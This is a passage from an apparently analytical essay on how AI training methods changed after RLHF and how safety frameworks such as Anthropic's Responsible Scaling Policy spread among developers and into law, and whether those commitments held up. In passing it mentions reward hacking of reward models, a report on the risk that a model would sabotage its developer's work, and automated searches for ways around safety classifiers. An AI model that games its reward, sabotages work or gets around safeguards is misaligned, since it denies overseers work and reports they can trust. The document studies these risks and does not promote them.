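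Some developers can do without human preferences at this stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in its reinforcement learning had a clear automatic check, so a reward model would only have added noise. But no program can reliably check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports training a small model in eight ways and finding that gains on checkable tasks behaved very differently from gains on open-ended ones. This gives some reason to expect that developers of general assistants will need both automatic checks and human preferences.

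Each of these alternatives got a chance, and RLHF probably helped two of them, because DPO uses RLHF's data and its formula for preferences, while constitutional AI uses most of RLHF's training process but gets its judgments from a different source.

### What developers combine now

By 2026 many developers were mixing these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, first trained a model to imitate good answers, then used DPO, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning worked better after DPO than after imitation alone. For many of the DPO pairs, the preferred answer came from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, so nobody had to compare the two.

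For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes the result depend heavily on the judge's quality. Many judges are now generative reward models, language models that can write an assessment before giving a score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites research finding that these models work better on unfamiliar answers than Bradley–Terry reward models do, which reduces the risk of reward hacking.

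*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. It drops conventional reward models and uses the model in training as the judge. The table compares it with three of the other reports.

| Report | How it scores open-ended answers | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | A generative reward model that follows written principles | Comparisons that train the reward model |
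| *GLM-5* | Rules, conventional reward models and generative ones | Expert answers as examples of good style |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | The model judges its own answers, using rubrics | A small, varied set of judgements |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | No open-ended tasks in reinforcement learning | Programs and known answers replace human comparisons |

*GLM-5* keeps conventional reward models because they are efficient and give steady scores, even though they are easier to fool. It also uses human writing because models trained only on other models' output tend to become wordy and formulaic.

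All four use a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead of PPO. GRPO generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Unlike PPO, it doesn't need an additional network to estimate how good an answer is likely to be.

The largest American developers publish less about how they train their models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better alignment to changes at several stages, including how the company grades answers during reinforcement learning.

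### The part that lasted

A commenter on Christiano's post had already noticed that people used "RLHF" to mean either a specific method, PPO with a reward model, or any reinforcement learning in which human reviewers supply the reward.

The 2022 RLHF recipe didn't remain the standard for long. *Nemotron 3 Super* still ends its main training with a stage called RLHF, but that stage keeps only the human comparisons from the 2022 recipe and uses neither PPO nor a conventional reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* needs few human comparisons.

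Models are still trained by judging their answers and making the better ones more likely. People are doing less of the judging themselves, but they still influence what counts as good. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* gives the example of AI judges that evaluate medical conversations using criteria learned from medical records and rubrics.

Developers changed nearly every component as soon as they found something better, so this was not lock-in. The wider approach of training on human feedback probably survived because it is useful, and others would probably have found it for the same reason. If it lasts 20 years and would otherwise have started one year later, its contingency is only 0.05. OpenAI's early work may have had more influence on the choice of PPO and a separate reward model, but that choice lasted only a few years.

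Some approaches may have lost out without leaving much evidence. One commenter on Christiano's post wanted researchers to steer ordinary pretrained models with carefully written prompts, worrying that RLHF makes a model's behaviour harder to predict by pushing it away from the patterns of human text. Christiano replied that if predicting web text were a good way to get things done, people could still do it. His argument is good on usefulness, since a company would have noticed a better product, but less convincing on safety, because customers can't easily see whether a model is more predictable in rare situations. As with gas-cooled reactors, nobody knows how well the other approach would have worked with the same investment.

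## How safety frameworks spread between AI developers and into law

Developers adopted RLHF because it gave customers a better product. A safety framework does little for customers and can delay a launch, yet twelve AI developers published one between September 2023 and early 2025. California, New York and the EU then made frameworks part of their rules for the largest developers. Publishing the first framework a few months earlier could have had large effects if that framework led to the others, but may have changed little if all twelve had a common cause, such as pressure from governments.

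### Emergence, cascade and internalisation

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages by which countries come to share a norm, meaning a standard of proper behaviour for members of a group.

In the first stage, emergence, a few committed people try to persuade governments, usually with an organisation behind them. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who had seen the wounded after the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the Red Cross, which persuaded armies to treat medical staff as neutral. The second stage is the norm cascade, when a practice spreads quickly because enough others already follow it. At this stage, governments join even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in or be well regarded. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

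Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point between emergence and cascade at roughly a third of countries. Campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty countries, about a third of those that then existed, to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. By May 1997, about 60 governments, again about a third of countries, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December.

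These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because any practice that eventually reaches most countries must pass one third at some point, and the list leaves out campaigns that failed. Finnemore and Sikkink also acknowledged that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. They thought it mattered which countries joined as well as how many; a ban on land mines, for example, gains little from a country that neither makes nor uses them.

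### A quarter of the group

Unlike historians, experimenters can vary the number of early adopters. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added accomplices who used a different name and never switched.

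In five groups, accomplices made up less than 25% of the members, and on average only 6% of the other members used the new name by the end. In the other five groups, accomplices made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other members used the new name. In one pair of groups, one extra accomplice made the difference between failure and success.

A simplified version of the researchers' model gives an idea of why the change is so abrupt. Suppose each ordinary person remembers the last 12 partners, uses whichever name was more common among them, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. If a share *x* of the group uses the new name, let *f*(*x*) be the chance that an ordinary person chooses it next. With a share *C* of accomplices, the new name's share in the next round is

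*C* + (1 − *C*) × *f*(*x*).

When accomplices make up 20% of the group, only about 1% of ordinary people meet enough of them to switch. Those converts win over very few others, so the new name's share stops at about 21%. When accomplices make up 25%, about 3% of ordinary people switch at first, just enough to make further conversions more likely in every round until almost everyone has switched. The tipping point is about 24%, close to the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues calculated for large groups.

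They stress that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the tipping point is higher when people have longer memories, but it stays well below half the group.

### Why a dozen companies are different

If twelve companies are deciding whether to adopt a practice, a tipping point of a quarter is three companies and a tipping point of a third is four. One company's decision or chance can take the group past either. Centola and colleagues found that the threshold is less exact in small groups over short periods, where it can fall between about 20% and 30%.

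The people in the experiment met anonymous strangers and didn't know how many others were in the group, whereas AI developers know who their competitors are. Developers can also read one another's policies and hire the people who wrote them, and they may care much more about what OpenAI does than about what a smaller company does.

The incentives also differ from those in the experiment, where participants had no reason to prefer one name and were always rewarded for matching. A developer that skips a costly safeguard may release its model sooner than competitors that apply it. A minority of companies committed to the safeguard could therefore lose business without persuading others to adopt it.

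A small group is also easier for an outsider to influence all at once. A minister can write to every leading AI company on the same day, so if several companies adopt a practice within a few months, that is only weak evidence that they were following one another.

### From one policy to twelve

The idea of a safety framework came largely from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September, asked developers to state five things:

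- which dangerous abilities their current safeguards couldn't handle
- which safeguards they needed
- how they would test for early signs of those abilities
- what they would do if a model went past the limit, including whether they would pause
- how outsiders could check that they kept their promises.

The central idea was an if-then commitment, a promise to apply specified safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a certain capability. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until it could reliably prevent that use. METR expected this to appeal both to people who thought AI extremely dangerous and to those who thought it too early to worry, because a developer could continue as normal if tests found no such capability. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt such a policy within a few months, and that regulators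 could later draw on their experience.

Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, on 19 September. METR had already been developing its proposal and discussing it privately, so the dates are misleading about who influenced whom. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the company's commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. It set up AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* explains that level 3 covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. The company left level 4 and above for later.

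OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), under which staff would grade each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or below. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024.

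Four days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American start-up, published frameworks in the summer of 2024, and most of the others that kept the promise did so around the Paris deadline. METR counted twelve frameworks by March 2025 and still twelve that December, in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Williams and Freund gave the same total in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* in March 2026.

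METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments that have no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices instead of writing a framework, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

This pattern doesn't fit a cascade very well. Only three of the first sixteen signatories, or 19%, had a framework when they met in Seoul. The number then rose mainly because of a promise with a deadline. It stopped rising for at least a year after reaching 12 out of 20, well past either tipping point. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the strongest Chinese models, had never joined the twenty. If a dangerous model from any developer can harm everyone, their participation may matter as much to this norm as a major land mine producer's does to a ban on land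 mines.

### What the companies copied

METR compared the twelve frameworks by looking for nine common elements.

| Element | Number of frameworks | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protecting the model from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
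| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

All twelve companies included the elements that are easiest to promise in general terms, such as updating the framework from time to time. The elements central to METR's original proposal spread less widely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published before the Seoul summit, have all nine elements, but only three of the nine later companies do (Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi). This comparison may make the frameworks look more alike than they are, because it records only whether an element is present, not how demanding it is.

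The companies also chose similar dangers to cover. Eleven of the twelve cover chemical or biological weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks. Only half list the automation of AI research, though METR counts it among the three most common. Persuasion was one of OpenAI's four areas in 2023, but OpenAI had dropped it from its main categories by 2025, at about the time Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation.

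Similar wording is better evidence of copying than similar topics. In 2023 OpenAI graded a model as a medium risk if it helped existing experts create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and as critical if it enabled an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft's framework, published in February 2025, uses the same four grades. Its medium grade is for a model that helps an expert develop a known threat, and its critical grade includes helping an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". Microsoft is unlikely to have arrived at this independently, but it was OpenAI's largest investor, so its staff may have learned about the grades directly instead of copying a published document. The wording also suggests that Microsoft based its framework mainly on OpenAI's, not Anthropic's.

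### Imitation, pressure and shared people

Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Anthropic's policy came first, but that doesn't show it influenced either company, since governments were asking all three for much the same thing.

OpenAI later described its framework as one way of keeping the promises leading developers made to the White House in July 2023. That September, the British technology secretary asked several companies for their safety policies ahead of an AI summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", a framework for managing risk as models become more capable. The companies published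 their answers on 27 October. That month, about five weeks after Anthropic published the first such policy, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a team that would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy".

But the government's request was probably not independent of METR's proposal. By 26 September, METR could cite a speech in which the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, discussed responsible scaling. If British officials got the idea from METR or the people around it, government pressure was partly another way for METR's proposal to reach every company.

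Some of the same people were also involved at several stages. METR credited Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, with much of the intellectual content of its proposal, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute. METR also thanked Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, for help presenting the idea. People who share colleagues and concerns may write similar policies without copying one another.

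The best independent evidence of influence comes from OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and has little reason to exaggerate others' influence. In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI acknowledged other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and linked to METR's proposal. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's approach draws on the proposal "first introduced by METR". That is good evidence that METR influenced OpenAI, but neither acknowledgement mentions Anthropic. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but they don't name the companies or explain how they know.

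Anthropic may have mattered mainly by showing that a developer would accept METR's idea of responsible scaling. It published its policy six weeks before the Bletchley summit, so British officials could describe responsible scaling as something companies were already doing. OpenAI's plan suggests that another framework would have appeared within months even without Anthropic.

A delay of a few months might still have changed what governments asked for. The July 2023 promises covered testing, but not what a company should do if a test found something dangerous. If METR's proposal had not been ready that autumn, the companies in Seoul might have promised more testing but no thresholds. However, officials had almost seven months between the summits to hear about if-then commitments from someone else. The early proposal may therefore have made a lasting difference, but the public record can't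 show whether it did.

### What legislators took over

The idea of responsible scaling reached politicians before most developers had a framework. In its September 2023 post, METR cited a press release in which Scott Wiener, a California state senator, discussed it. Wiener later wrote SB 53.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A California State Assembly committee added thresholds to the bill, following recommendations from an expert working group set up by Governor Newsom. This is some evidence that companies influenced the law partly through experts who had studied their practices.

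Existing practice also made the law easier to pass. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that many developers already followed. In Kingdon's terms, the cost was tolerable and some of the affected companies already accepted the idea. But legislators had less success with provisions that went beyond existing practice. A later analysis by the California State Assembly records that they addressed opponents' concerns by dropping compulsory independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.

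New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of very serious harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December, after agreeing with the legislature to remove the ban and bring the bill close to California's law. According to Davis Polk, the final version will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. Morrison Foerster notes that the changes also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

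The EU relies on a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission and published in July 2025. A developer can sign the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, or find its own way of complying. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As the table shows, the code is closer to METR's original proposal than the American laws are.

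| Subject | SB 53 requires a large developer to | The EU code requires a signatory to | The company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Describe how it sets and assesses them | Set measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model hasn't reached | Where each threshold lies |
| Safeguards | Describe how it applies them and judges whether they are adequate | Keep risks at an acceptable level | Which safeguards to use |
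| Stopping | No general duty to stop | Proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable | What counts as acceptable |
| Outside checks | Describe how it uses outside assessors | Have independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions | Which evaluators to use |
| Publication | Publish the framework | Give it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary if necessary | How much detail the public sees |

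The laws thus required companies to have a framework but let them decide most of its content, so American legislators did not have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much. This may have been wise, because the thresholds of 2023 were early guesses and a law could have made them hard to change. But it also lets two companies comply with SB 53 while one accepts far more risk than the other.

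The EU code changed the content of at least one framework. The code requires every signatory to consider the risk of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI covers manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, although it had dropped persuasion from the main categories of its own policy. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has not yet set any tiers for it.

### What a company can still change

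Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a compliance framework separate from their own safety policy. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, and keeps its Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy. Anthropic similarly wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate.

When Anthropic introduced its compliance document, it argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. The law does make this harder for commitments in compliance documents, because a developer that significantly changes one must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the rule largely does not cover Anthropic's voluntary document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, including the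 February 2026 revision that removed an implied promise to pause.

A legal compliance framework can keep a commitment that a developer drops from its voluntary policy. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy in that revision, but the compliance framework it published for January 2026 covers both.

A company can also change the safety framework the law requires if it explains why, and the explanation doesn't have to persuade a regulator. Penalties under SB 53 go up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. The developer can also withhold parts of its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that the developer must describe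 the nature of what it leaves out and keep the full text for five years.

New York may be stricter than California in practice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's financial regulator will have broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act, so it could ask for more detail without waiting for legislators. In California, the legislature would have to amend the law.

### The model card

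The model card is a simpler and older document. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in October 2018. They wanted every trained model to come with a short description of what it was for, who made it, how it was tested and where it might fail. Developers would report test results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor performance for some groups. One of the paper's two examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs, with error rates by age and gender.

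Early adoption came partly through software. The model-sharing site Hugging Face displays a card on each model's page and provides a template, so a developer can add one in a few minutes. This is the kind of increasing return that Arthur's model depends on, because users learn where to look for information and developers learn what to write.

Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of these cards in 2024. About three-quarters had a section on training, but only about 17% had one on limitations, 15% on evaluation and 2% on environmental impact. Developers most often left out some of the sections that are most useful for judging a model's risks. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, downloads rose moderately. Developers may therefore have a commercial reason to write better cards, although downloads are a poor measure of safety.

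Frontier developers made the card much longer. In March 2023, OpenAI published a 60-page card for GPT-4, which it called a system card because it covers safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, had about 120 pages. These documents are largely about dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, which the 2018 proposal hardly mentioned. Results for different groups of people, which were much of the card's original purpose, have become a small part.

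Long safety documents can still be incomplete or late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. Google explained that its release was experimental, and OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Finnemore and Sikkink would count these explanations as evidence of a norm, because a company doesn't need to justify breaking a rule that nobody expects it to follow. They gave the example of the United States explaining why it still needed land mines in Korea.

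The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index had some stricter criteria and covered different companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that each developer disclosed less. But even where companies are strongly expected to publish something, there is still no settled standard for how much they should include.

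SB 53 requires frontier developers to report on each new frontier model, and they can include the report in a model card or system card. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. As with frameworks, legislators adopted a format that companies already used and left much of the content open. A developer that tests a model for two days and one that tests for two months can both comply if they follow their own frameworks and accurately describe what they did.

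## Whether early safety commitments survive competition and technical change

A company can change a safety framework it wrote itself. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer implied that the company would stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough. That commitment had lasted about two years and five months.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

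Anthropic earlier made if-then commitments not to train or release a model beyond a given capability level until the safeguards were ready. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Implied pause if safeguards were inadequate | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
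| Security against theft by governments | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Risk reporting | Reports on particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Future safety work | Stricter safeguards for later levels, largely undefined | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |

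The weapons safeguards include classifiers, AI models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic began using them in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. By its own assessment, it has also made progress on the roadmap, completing two goals by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished another goal, an automated system for finding ways around the classifiers, in October, almost three months early.

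Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, retains promises to delay development or release in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic would wait until its own were at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change.

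### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic acknowledged that no competitor had yet put it in this position, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

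Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a capability threshold would persuade governments to act. But it found that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, and that American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that its highest security level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

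Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They valued the new reports, especially those on unreleased models, but still worried that Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a report that admits high risk while justifying a release is unlikely to get the same attention.

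Others accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safeguards fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. By this account, Anthropic gained goodwill and recruits from a commitment it could drop once keeping it became inconvenient.

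The policy had always contained an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any case where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Careful readers could therefore have known that the commitment was conditional. But the 2023 exception was so narrow that people could reasonably have expected Anthropic to pause in an ordinary race, and the critics are right that version 3 changed the substance of the commitment.

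### A delay after the commitment had gone

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he wanted at least six weeks to strengthen security and improve alignment, and would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

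Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Three weeks earlier, though, Anthropic had told investors it had reached its policy's threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The most similar threshold in the 2025 version of the policy would have required security strong enough to resist theft by governments. Version 3.4 only recommends such security to the industry, so Anthropic could choose the length of its delay and the conditions for ending it.

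thezvi had promised in April to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause. Six weeks may not qualify. Amodei called it substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news may have contributed. While the policy implied that Anthropic would pause, the company never announced a pause under it. The delay is evidence that a company can slow down without such a commitment, but a later chief executive could just as easily decide otherwise.

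### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025, ten months before version 3, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind had warned in February 2025 that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

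Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their commitments. These two clauses came before version 3, so they can't be responses to it. They may have been partly influenced by Anthropic's wider exception of October 2024, or all three companies may have independently seen the same problem.

A safeguard that developers may drop if a competitor does can discourage any of them from dropping it first. Suppose the safeguard costs each developer $100 million a year, and a developer that drops it alone would also take $200 million in profit from slower competitors. Dropping it is worth $300 million if the others keep theirs. If they would respond by dropping theirs too, the extra profit soon disappears and only the $100 million saving remains. That is still an incentive to drop the safeguard, and once one developer does, the clause lets the others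 follow. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it would weaken its safeguards, but being slightly more protective than a careless developer may not provide much protection.

Amodei (2026) believes competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He says those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice after a few candidates did this. He has an obvious interest in believing this and gives no figures. If he is right, the effect should be strongest for practices that recruits can see and compare. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though it would not necessarily delay a model while doing so.

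### How well companies keep their promises

A company can leave a commitment in its policy while doing little to fulfill it. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises they had made to the White House, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting models against theft, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. That low average may partly reflect undisclosed work, since companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, but it is also easy for companies to neglect a promise that outsiders can't check.

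Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them from risk management in other industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best feature of every framework would have reached only about 52%. The scores measure how much the companies promised, so a company could score badly and still keep every promise.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own safety policy. It reported that its latest evaluations had been three days late, that some had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and that one set of tests had not been designed to give the required safety margin. It judged the risk minimal each time. It then extended the policy's testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, arguing that rushed tests were worse and that nobody could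 yet predict such a margin reliably. But the review also shows that a company can respond to a missed requirement by relaxing it.

Public disclosure improved and then worsened. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in October 2023, then rose, but lost most of that gain in 2025. Changes in the index explain some of the fall, but Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Meta had ranked first in 2023 and did not stay near the top, despite its high score and the publicity that came with it.

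### Learning or erosion

Engineers at NASA saw damage to the seals of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets for years before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Each safe flight made the damage easier to accept. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers work under similar pressures. The paper also describes Boeing's 737 MAX, for which company employees did much of the safety work that the regulator nominally oversaw. It cites a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in every industry it covered.

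The history is good evidence that capable, well-meaning people can let standards slip, but not of how often this leads to disaster, because Barkett and colleagues chose three accidents with unusually complete records. They also have no direct evidence that standards are slipping inside AI companies, and they acknowledge that a company might weaken a policy because its standards are eroding or because it has learned something. They suggest checking whether revisions follow new information about safety, which would point to learning, or competitive pressure, which would point to erosion.

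Anthropic's list of revisions allows a rough version of this comparison.

| Revision | Change | Case for learning | Case for erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Six months between full evaluations instead of three | Rushed tests were worse | Anthropic had just missed the old deadline |
| May 2025 | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | Theft by staff added little to the weapons risk | The change came eight days before the standard first applied |
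| February 2026 | No implied pause | Some safeguards proved impossible for one company | Anthropic cited its competitors |
| April 2026 | An independent trust can demand outside review of Risk Reports | Oversight needed strengthening | None |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see full Risk Reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | A growing company has more secrets to protect | Fewer people can object |

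The gradual widening of the exception for competitors is the best evidence of erosion, because Barkett and colleagues name such widening as something to look for. The trust's new power is evidence against a simple decline. Most of the other changes could plausibly be read either way, partly because safety information and competitive pressure tend to arrive together. When a company develops a new model, it learns about its tests and gains a product to sell at the same time. One company's revisions are too few to settle the question, and the explanations in the list are Anthropic's own.

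### When passing a test settles nothing

Some commitments fail even when a company wants to keep them, because its tests can no longer show whether newer models are dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. When models failed these tests, the company could argue that they were of little use to someone making a weapon. Passing doesn't prove that a model would be of much use, since a person also needs materials and practical skill. Anthropic supported a large trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

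An early threshold can also turn out to be too low. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later, the company concluded that these abilities did not justify stricter safeguards and changed the threshold to trigger further testing instead. Keeping the original commitment would have cost money for little benefit.

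The threshold for AI research has changed most. In 2025, a model reached the first of two levels if it could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped this level in Version 3, along with the requirement to make a full safety case once a model reached it. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work.

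The main measure is now Anthropic's rate of progress. The company counts the threshold as met if it sees or expects two years' progress in one, and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the doubling. For example, if developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and use it three times as efficiently, the gain is equivalent to nine times as much compute, so two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI help doesn't count if it only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, so a model could do a great deal of the research without triggering the threshold.

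No test of a single model can settle this. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that the model had probably not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Both statements can be true, but outsiders can't check a judgement about unbuilt models. Anthropic was cautious in declaring the threshold met early, but a company that wanted to avoid the consequences could use the same freedom to wait.

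### Models at work before their release

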